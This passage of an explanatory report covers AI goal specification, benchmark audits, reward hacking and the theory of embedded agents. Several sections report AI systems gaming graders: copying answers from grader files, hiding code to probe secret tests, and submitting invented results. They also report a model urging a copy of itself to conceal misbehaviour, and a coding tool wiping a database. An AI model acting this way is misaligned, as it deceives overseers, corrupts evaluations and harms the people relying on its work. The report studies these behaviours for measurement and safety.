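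Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, argued that AIXI is not fully autonomous, because a "teacher" has to supply the rewards that define its tasks. He proposed an agent that needs no teacher because its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. He proved that, for a certain class of horizons, its behaviour eventually becomes optimal by this standard. But such an agent would study a kitchen and have no reason to clean it. It needs no teacher only because Orseau chose its goal, and few people want a machine with that goal.

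### Letting the designer choose any goal

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace AIXI's total reward with a utility function that the designer can choose. This function scores the whole history of actions and observations, so the environment can return observations without rewards. Part of their motivation is the safety argument that a reward-maximising agent would seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever form the rewards take.

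An optimal policy provably exists for every continuous utility function. A utility function is continuous if a long enough initial part of a history determines the whole history's utility to any desired precision. A sum of discounted rewards is continuous because rewards in the distant future add very little to the total.

Without this condition there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step *t* earns 1 − 1/*t*. The reward is 0.5 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100, and waiting one more step always increases it, but an agent that never presses the button earns nothing.

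The designer also has to decide what a history is worth if it stops. As the second section explained, some programs in the universal prior stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter point out that one can read this as the agent's death or as a gap in its knowledge. In their example, a safe action earns 1 per step, while a risky one earns 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. If the end means death, with no further reward, always taking the risk is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …), or 2/3, so the agent plays safe.

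Under the other reading, the agent does not know what happens after the predictions stop, and assumes the worst. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so the worst case is a reward of 1 at every later step. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, and the agent takes it. The agent's beliefs are the same under both readings. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the death reading is usually right, and they say that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism.

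The theorem widens the range of goals AIXI can have, but the designer still has to write the utility function. This is harder than handing out rewards in one respect, because the kitchen owner has to judge only what actually happens, whereas a utility function has to score every possible history in advance. With the 40 outcomes per step from the second section, there are about 10³² histories of 20 steps, so the designer needs a general rule. That rule has to work on camera images and motor commands, because the history doesn't directly record whether the kitchen is clean.

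### How developers state goals

For qualities that no program can check, such as whether an answer is helpful, developers of AI systems ask people to compare pairs of answers. They train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its scores as rewards. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers one answer is 1/(1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is its score minus the other answer's. A difference of 1 means a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Comparing answers lets people convey a preference that they could not define. But the reward model learns what raters approve of, which may differ from what is true or useful when raters cannot judge those qualities.

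Developers can often check results in mathematics and programming automatically, by comparing an answer with a known solution or running tests on the code. OpenAI trained its o1 model this way and other laboratories followed, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Automatic checks are consistent and take little effort to run, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests for a programming task, though some are better designed than others.

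A rubric is a written list of criteria that a language model uses to grade an attempt. A rubric for contract summaries might give one point for naming both parties, one for stating when the contract ends, and no points at all if the summary invents a clause. Writing the rubric takes less work than writing a program that recognises a good summary, but the grade then depends on how well the grading model understands both the criteria and the summary.

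Increasingly, developers combine such graders with purpose-built training environments. An environment determines what actions the system can take and what effects they have. It might be a copy of a holiday rental website with invented listings. A task within it pairs an instruction, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a given city on certain dates, with a grader that decides whether the system succeeded. The instruction and the grader, rather than the website, define the goal, and only the grader affects the reward.

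The grader also has to separate good attempts from bad ones. A common training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones, so if all of them fail, the system learns nothing. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% success rate has about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Developers therefore need new tasks as their models improve, so the work of stating goals continues.

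### What training environments cost

Barber and Denain collected these prices, mostly from interviews:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | usually $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Supply contract | often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

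They also cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks.

It is unclear how many laboratories buy environments, because most of the market operates out of public view. *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (Çelebi, 2025) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as investors. Barber and Denain add that laboratories increasingly build environments themselves, and mention job advertisements by xAI and Anthropic. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, lists nine sellers and says there are many others.

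A billion dollars is little compared with the cost of computation. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026. The two figures come from companies of different sizes, but the gap is large enough that the conclusion probably holds for both.

The balance looks different for a single task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens, for a total of $480. If developers use the task in five training runs, the computation costs $2,400, somewhat more than the price of a typical task. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in persuading laboratories to pay more for them. Its result also depends heavily on the assumptions, since a task used only once costs $480 to train on. But the basic argument is sound,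 because a developer with a faulty grader loses the money spent on computation as well as the price of the task.

Spending is an imperfect measure of how much work the goal requires, because part of the price of an environment pays for the simulated world and the figures leave out the laboratories' own staff. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that the main difficulty was producing more tasks without losing quality. They could find experts but struggled to manage them and check their work. Their most important criterion for quality was that a high reward must mean the system did the task, and one founder said it took "many many iterations" to achieve this.

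### How often do careful people state a goal wrongly?

Companies do not usually publish their training tasks, so outsiders cannot check them for errors. Benchmarks give some idea of the error rate, because they also consist of instructions and graders. Audits of three well-known benchmarks found many faults, even though experts had written or reviewed the problems.

The first is SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems that Zhang and colleagues used to test their self-modifying agent. Each problem comes from a real fix to open-source software and includes the tests that the software's maintainers wrote for it. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 such problems and kept 500.

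OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other correct ones. One task was to make a program read type information, but the tests failed any solution without a function called "get_annotation", a name the instructions never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the instructions. A further 5.1% had other faults.

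The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI audited, not the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. Suppose 80 of 500 problems have tests that reject correct solutions, and a model solves 85% of the other 420. It fails the 80 faulty problems and 63 others, so 56% of the problems it fails are faulty, compared with 16% of the full set. In the actual benchmark, the 82 problems found to be faulty make up 16.4% of the set. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 500 problems, and an audit of problems that a model fails is unlikely to find tests that are too easy to pass.

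If all 82 problems were impossible, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so there was little left to measure. Scores could still rise because models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning showed that it remembered a parameter name the tests required but the instructions omitted.

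OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. In the audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken. Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

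These are shares of the whole benchmark, but they leave out any broken task that the filter missed. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks and failed 19.7%, so if 30% are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. One explanation is weak tests, which was the label engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Another is copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

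FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems written by expert mathematicians, should be easier to grade, because each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that after further human review, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. The share was 38% for the 50 hardest problems, so the errors were not confined to the most advanced mathematics.

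| Benchmark | Size | Examined closely | Faulty | Share of full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 that o3 often failed | 82 | at least 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, agent review | 731 | 286 flagged by a filter | 200 | 27.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers | 731 | 286 flagged by a filter | 249 | 34.1% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | whole set, with AI assistance | 147 | 42% |

The rates are not strictly comparable, since a small correction to a mathematics problem may matter less than a test that rejects every valid program. Training tasks may also have a different error rate. Laboratories want huge numbers of them, which makes careful review harder, but they can also watch for tasks that no model solves. Even so, the conditions for stating a goal were unusually favourable, because experts wrote the tasks, answers were clearly right or wrong, and reviewers had time to check the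 tasks. Most of what people want from a general AI is harder to specify than a repair to a Python program.

Even in formal mathematics, someone has to state the goal correctly. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In announcing a benchmark of unsolved problems written in Lean, Epoch AI points out that a valid proof settles a question only if the translation into Lean is correct. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the translator forgets "greater than 2", the statement is false, and a system can refute it in one line by pointing to 2. Epoch's benchmark has 68 problems, of which AI translated 18. Those translations passed an initial review, but Epoch warns that it has no Lean experts and that errors may remain.

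### When systems exploit the grader

The two main kinds of grading error have different effects in training. A test that rejects every solution gives all attempts the same score, so the system learns nothing and the computation is wasted. A test that accepts a wrong solution rewards it, and the system may then learn to look for such errors. Scoring well on the stated measure without doing what it was meant to capture is called reward hacking. The kitchen robot that hides dishes in the oven is an example.

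METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran into this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

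The result depends almost entirely on how one scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of equal length, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the five attempts are excluded. The scoring rule therefore determines whether tasks of this length fall beyond the model's 50% horizon or within it. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

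METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Some of those benchmarks came from OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. The measurement varies by a factor of 24, and anyone who uses time horizons to forecast general AI has to decide how to handle that variation.

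*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), a controlled study of what causes reward hacking, tested 13 models on tasks they could solve honestly but that also offered shortcuts. In one task, the model had to find certain entries in a large log file, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 finished in two steps by looking through the folders, finding a file the grader used, and copying the answers from it. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a statistical model. It read the program that checked submissions, saw that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted invented results with an empty file in place of the model.

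The rate of such shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 longer chains of tasks, so a rate of zero does not mean that a model never takes shortcuts. In 72% of the episodes, the model's written reasoning explicitly justified the shortcut. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, described its invented results as a way to produce a valid submission in the time available.

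Thaman also made the shortcuts harder to take, for instance by removing access to the grader's files. This cut the rate of exploits by 87.7%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models solved as many tasks as before. Without access to the answers, o3 did the log task honestly. A large part of the problem therefore lay in the tasks, and fairly simple changes fixed it. But Thaman already knew which shortcuts to look for, whereas a developer building a new environment has to find them first.

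### Do language models already know what people mean?

The kitchen robot hides the dishes because it learns only from button presses. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing about kitchens that putting dirty dishes in an oven does not make a kitchen clean. One might therefore argue that developers no longer need to state goals exactly, because they can ask for what they want in a sentence, as they would ask a colleague, and the model will infer the rest.

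The audits provide some evidence for this. In one SWE-bench Verified problem, the description specified one repair, but the tests also checked for two others. OpenAI found that models often made the specified repair correctly but failed the tests. The models had understood the request, but the tests, which were the formal statement of the goal, were wrong. AI systems also helped to find errors in SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath, which required comparing each task's instructions with what its grader accepted. On SWE-bench Pro, the engineers agreed with the AI-assisted review about the type of fault in 74% of cases. OpenAI notes that checks on this scale would have been too expensive until recently. So even where people still need an exact statement of the goal, a language model can help to write and correct it.

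Some models have also become less likely to exploit mistakes in a goal. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, found a downward trend in reward hacking among Anthropic's reasoning models. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that the reward hacking seen in earlier Claude models no longer appears in recent ones, based on tests of Claude Opus 4.8. Barber and Denain say that models in general improved in this respect over the previous year, though their interviewees still considered reward hacking a top concern.

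However, a model may understand what people want and still do something else. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests conflicted with the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54.0% of the tasks in one set, even though the researchers had carefully worded their prompts to discourage it. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. If models cheated because they misunderstood the instructions, one would expect the more capable models to cheat less.

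The clearest evidence comes from Thaman's comparison of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which have the same architecture and pretraining and so started with the same knowledge of what people mean. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Because all of their later training differed, the comparison does not prove that reinforcement learning alone caused the gap. But it does show that knowledge from pretraining is not enough to prevent reward hacking, and that what developers reward afterwards can matter a great deal. The argument that exact goals are unnecessary does not account for this, because developers still need graders to train the model that is supposed to make graders unnecessary.

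Cheating also depends on how clear and how hard the task is. In *EvilGenie*, all three commercial coding agents tested hacked far more often on ambiguous problems. A good grasp of people's intentions should help most on such problems, though it can also be hard to say what an honest solution would be. Thaman found that models that almost never used exploits on standard tasks used them more often on harder versions. *Coding or Cheating?* compared eight models on twenty tasks. At least one model tried to cheat on all but two of the tasks, and more models tried on the harder ones. A model that behaves well on everything it can do easily may therefore still cheat on tasks at the limit of its ability, which matter most for judging progress towards general AI.

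For the same reason, falling rates of reward hacking are hard to interpret. *EvilGenie* leaves open the possibility that cheating has only moved to harder tasks, and METR suggests that models may learn to hide it. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that such behaviour was still easy to detect, and says it could become more worried if later models showed much less of it.

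How precisely a goal must be stated depends largely on who checks the result. A programmer who asks for a repair and reads the code can correct a misunderstanding with one more sentence. In this kind of use, a language model's understanding of ordinary requests already saves much of the work that the theory leaves to the designer. In training, 500,000 tasks with 64 attempts each produce 32 million attempts, more than any person can read. The grader's scores therefore determine what the system learns, even when they are wrong.

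## Which assumptions of the theory fail for an agent inside the world?

Universal AI and the learning theory around it assume that an agent is outside the world, can hold a complete model of it, can recover from its mistakes, and has one consistent set of preferences. An embedded agent, which is physically part of the world it reasons about, can't rely on any of these assumptions. For example, even if the kitchen robot has a perfectly stated goal and an excellent model of kitchens, a leaking pipe or its own arm could break its computer. AIXI doesn't face this risk because it is defined as separate from the world.

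### The agent stands outside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and nothing in the game can touch his brain. Emmy, the paper's embedded agent, is part of the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same material as everything else in it, so the world can damage her, copy her or change how she thinks.

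The AIXI equation puts the agent in Alexei's position. Each candidate program takes the agent's actions as inputs, and each maximum over a later action assumes that the agent will still pick the best one. A program that simulated the whole kitchen from the laws of physics would also simulate the robot's computer, so it would compute the robot's movements itself and not need the inputs. AIXI can still represent some kinds of harm, for example with a program in which the robot's actions have no effect after a flood. But it has to treat this as a peculiar fact about the outside world, because none of its hypotheses connects the computer under the sink with its own decisions.

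One possible repair is to have the agent predict its own actions as well. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies this version, called joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI scores programs by how well they predict observations and rewards, given the actions. Joint AIXI also gives programs credit for predicting the actions, and this can make its predictions unreliable. In one simple world, the reward always equals the last action, either 0 or 1. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes, but Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes reliable.

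The problem arises partly because some programs stop producing output, so the predictor's probabilities may not add up to 1. Rescaling them at every step lets the predictor learn any world that involves no chance. Nobody knows whether this also works for worlds with chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely. The bad action sequences are also worst cases, and joint AIXI may never choose them, so the theorem does not show that the agent would behave badly.

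An agent that knows too much about itself faces a different problem. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with an agent that knows its own source code and can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note. The agent searches for a proof of what it would get in each case. It takes the five if it proves that the five is better, and otherwise takes the ten. The problem arises with the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0", because a proof of it would lead the agent to take the five.

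If the agent found a proof of this statement, it would take the five dollars, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the five dollars. More thinking does not help, because the proof is valid.

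Using probabilities does not remove the difficulty. If an agent is certain that it will take the ten, then the probability of any result given that it takes the five is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant know of no satisfactory general account of what "if I did otherwise" should mean for such an agent.

Working agents have managed without a formal theory of agents inside the world. A language model is trained on text that describes how water damages computers, and it compares two options without first proving which one it will choose. When one of Zhang and colleagues' self-modifying coding agents produced a broken copy of itself, the original was still in the archive. Engineers use backups, restricted permissions and isolated test environments to maintain much of the separation between agent and environment that AIXI assumes. These protections work as long as the agent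 cannot interfere with them, and engineers rely on them more when the agent is more capable and has wider access.

### The world is small enough to model

Bayes' rule only shifts probability among hypotheses the agent already has. Solomonoff's predictor is reliable because the true process is among its hypotheses, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth.

The assumption that an agent's list of possible environments includes the real one fails when two AIXI agents play rock-paper-scissors against each other. Each considers every computable opponent, but its actual opponent is another AIXI, which is not computable and so is not on the list. A longer list does not solve the problem, because an agent that plans with it is harder to compute than anything on it. Agents with limited computing time face the same difficulty. If an agent tests 1,000 models of its opponent for up to 1,000 steps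 each, it needs about a million steps, so a copy of this agent is far too slow to be one of the 1,000 models.

In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a solution, the reflective oracle, on which AIQI's guarantee also relies. This hypothetical device answers whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above *p*, even if the program itself consults the device. It avoids contradictions by answering at random when the probability is exactly *p*. For example, a program could ask whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the device answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so the random answer is allowed.

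Such a device lets two agents each include the other among their hypotheses, because both are programs that consult the same oracle. Each agent's hypotheses then include the true world again, and its predictions of the other agent can converge. Self-AIXI, the agent that predicts its own behaviour instead of planning, can use the same device to include a true hypothesis about itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. One reflective oracle is limit computable, so an ordinary program could approximate the agent's choices ever more closely. Nobody has shown this for exact AIXI. But the agent still needs unlimited computation, and it is unclear how the theory would handle an agent that improves itself.

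*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to build a general theory of agents that model one another. Each agent predicts whole universes, which include itself as well as its surroundings, so its own choice is evidence about what similar agents will do.

The clearest example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same system. Suppose each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed will defect, since that gets it 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both copies reason this way and get 1. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. Even if the copies are imperfect, cooperating has the higher expected value when the chance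 of a matching choice is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory, and they disagree about whether it is rational, because one copy's choice does not cause the other's.

Meulemans and colleagues also prove that the universal prior favours universes containing similar agents. This follows from the prior's bias towards short programs, because a program that describes one agent and reuses the description is shorter than one that describes two unrelated agents.

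This part of the theory addresses a problem developers face. They usually train a model by reinforcement learning on its own past attempts, which works well when the surroundings stay the same. When other agents are learning too, past attempts become a poor guide. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the most impressive results with several learning agents come from purely competitive or purely cooperative settings, and that mixed situations such as negotiations remain unsolved. Copies of one model already work alongside each other, and in one case GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy to conceal evidence. Developers can't use the theory's solution because they have no reflective oracle. They have a pretrained network that can predict both its own actions and other people's, but they mostly use it as a starting point for training rather than to forecast how others will change.

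A reflective oracle puts the true world back among the agent's hypotheses, but Emmy could not store such a hypothesis because she is smaller than the world that contains her. Lewandowski and colleagues make this big-world argument precise by placing the agent in a world like Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of cells in which the next colour of each cell depends on its eight neighbours. Such a grid can carry out any computation, so a pattern on it can be an agent. The agent senses and acts through the cells at the pattern's edge. The grid is larger than any such pattern, and the paper proves that the agent faces a world with infinitely many states and sees only part of it.

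By the paper's measure, any agent that stops learning therefore falls short of what it could achieve. This result is partly built into the measure, which rewards behaviour that only an agent that keeps learning can continue to predict. The argument is persuasive for a general AI, though a robot that only washes dishes may do perfectly well with a fixed model. Continual learning is a known weakness of current models. Developers compensate by training new versions, letting models search for recent information and giving them somewhere to keep notes, but they would clearly like a better solution.

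### Mistakes can be undone

An agent in an unfamiliar world cannot be expected to act perfectly at first, but it might be expected to do so eventually. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) calls an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best possible in every computable world. The paper proves that no deterministic agent, meaning one that always acts the same way after the same history, can achieve this under any computable discount rule.

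The proof uses two worlds with two actions, "up" and "down". In the first world, "up" always earns 0.5 and "down" earns nothing, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". The second world is the same until the agent has stopped making those runs. After that, once the agent chooses "down" enough times in a row, every later "down" earns 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, six times in a row is enough.

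The agent never tries six in a row, so it sees what it would see in the first world and goes on earning 0.5. An agent that kept choosing "down" would have an expected value of 0.77 (on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1). If the agent did keep testing runs of six, it would find the treasure in the second world but fail in the first, because it would repeatedly lose reward there.

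Lattimore and Hutter also define a weaker standard, which requires only that the agent's average shortfall shrink to zero. Some incomputable agents meet it under some discount rules, but under one rule, whose horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, no deterministic agent does. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would meet this standard, but Orseau disproved the conjecture in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Leike and Hutter showed that, for the same reason, AIXI can keep the bias of a bad prior forever.

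An agent can get around the impossibility proof by exploring at random. For example, it can explore with probability 1/*t* at step *t*, which means about 14 exploratory actions in the first million steps. After that it explores less and less often but never stops. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes a more elaborate agent called Inq that also uses randomness. Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length and is more likely to take one if it expects to learn more from it. It does not commit to finishing an expedition, because the value of its policy would drop sharply each time it was locked into a long one. The paper proves that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal with probability 1, provided it does not become more and more far-sighted over time.

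This success has an unpleasant consequence. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, published a year later by the same three researchers (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020), proves that for a strongly optimal agent, every event, including the agent's own destruction, will either happen or become permanently out of reach.

The agent can never rule out that some untested course of action leads to better results, so it has to keep trying everything. If an action destroys the agent 1% of the time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. If the agent is not destroyed, it must lose the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. A robot that cannot reach the stairs, the sink or the power socket cannot destroy itself, but it is also not very useful.

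The theorem assumes that the true world offers no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum forever. An agent that had found one could stop looking. This assumption is easier to accept for the real world than the requirement that the agent do well in every computable world, which forces it to test possibilities that a sensible person would dismiss.

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is final. Cohen and colleagues propose instead that the agent leave exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, sometimes lets the mentor choose its actions, more often when it expects to learn a lot. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops needing help. In a simple test world where some mistakes were permanent, it outperformed both a weak mentor and the agents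 that explored for themselves. This guarantee is much weaker than asymptotic optimality because it only ensures that the agent does at least as well as a mentor who already knows how to survive.

The assumption that mistakes can be undone holds in training because developers have made it true. In pretraining, a model learns from records of what people did, including many accidents that it does not have to repeat. During reinforcement learning, it practises on copies of websites and programs that the developers can reset after every attempt. The assumption fails when the agent acts on real systems. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which an AI coding tool wiped a software company's database. A backup or a request for permission would deal with that kind of mistake, but neither helps a company that has already released a harmful product or lost its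 customers' trust.

### The agent has one consistent set of preferences

AIXI has a utility function because Hutter gave it one. Many people have argued that any sufficiently capable agent will act as if it had one too, whatever its designers intended, because otherwise others could exploit it. The argument has three premises:

1. A capable agent avoids exploitation. It will not make a series of choices that leaves it worse off, by its own standards, than another series it could have chosen.
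2. An agent can avoid exploitation only if its preferences satisfy certain axioms.
3. An agent whose preferences satisfy those axioms acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

The third premise is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Their axioms require the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them (completeness), and its preferences must never form a cycle (transitivity). If it prefers one option to another, it must also prefer a 50% chance of the first to a 50% chance of the second when the other 50% gives the same outcome in both gambles (independence). If it ranks one option between two others, it must be indifferent between that option and some gamble on the other two (continuity).

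The case for the second premise is easiest to see with transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a dollar each time to swap a fruit for one it prefers. If it starts with the cherry, it will pay to swap it for the banana, then the apple, then the cherry again, ending up with the same fruit and three dollars less.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales concluded that the argument fails, though he thinks we can learn something from its failure about how to model advanced AI. One weak point is the first premise, because an agent may be exploitable in principle but never meet anyone who exploits it. Checking for inconsistency may also cost more than the few dollars it would save the agent, since a set of 500 possible outcomes contains over 20 million groups of three, and the agent's preferences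 within any of them could be circular.

In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, also a philosopher, argues against the second premise. He mainly disputes completeness. Suppose an agent prefers a week in Paris with 100 euros to a week in Paris without it, but has no preference between either of these and a week in Rome. It might swap Paris with the money for Rome, and then Rome for Paris without the money, and so lose 100 euros. But the agent can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It may still make the first swap, but it will refuse the second. The agent therefore can't be exploited, even though its preferences are incomplete.

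John Wentworth and David Lorell have replied that such an agent could often do better by committing in advance to certain trades, which would gradually fill the gaps in its preferences. If so, complete preferences are sometimes an advantage, but this doesn't show that an agent without them must suffer a sure loss. The defence of independence has a similar weakness, because an agent that makes a plan at the start and sticks to it can violate the axiom without losing money.

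The claim that capable agents maximise utility predicts nothing until someone specifies which outcomes the agent cares about. In universal AI, a utility function can score whole histories, so any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, the agent that paid three dollars to get its cherry back could have been maximising a function that gives 1 to exactly that history and 0 to all others. Whether a real system has stable preferences over the specified outcomes is an empirical question.

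### What experiments on language models found

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included getting a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" counted as indifferent.

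They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. The function gives every outcome an average utility and a variance, which allows for some randomness in the answers. If the averages of two outcomes differ by 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the one with the higher average 84% of the time. The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. In the largest models, the chance that three outcomes formed a circle fell below 1%, compared with 25% for random choices. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately for larger models.

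The preferences a model reports in a questionnaire may not guide its decisions, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option over 60% of the time. This is strong evidence that the questionnaire preferences are connected to the open-ended answers, although the models still often chose something else.

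One of the paper's results counts against full consistency. GPT-4o's choices between money now and more money later fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Larger models fitted this pattern better. Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward by 1 plus the delay in months. It prefers 100 dollars now to 150 next month, because 150 divided by 2 is only 75. It also prefers 150 dollars in 13 months to 100 in 12 months, but once the 12 months have passed, it will switch to the 100. Someone could charge it once for choosing the 150 dollars and again for switching. Mazeika and colleagues did not test whether the models reverse their choices in this way.

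Hägele and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that capable models often fail like a "hot mess" instead of pursuing a wrong goal consistently. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much the individual answers scatter around that average. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. For a programming task with a single test, it works out as follows:

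| Runs that pass | Total error | Bias squared | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
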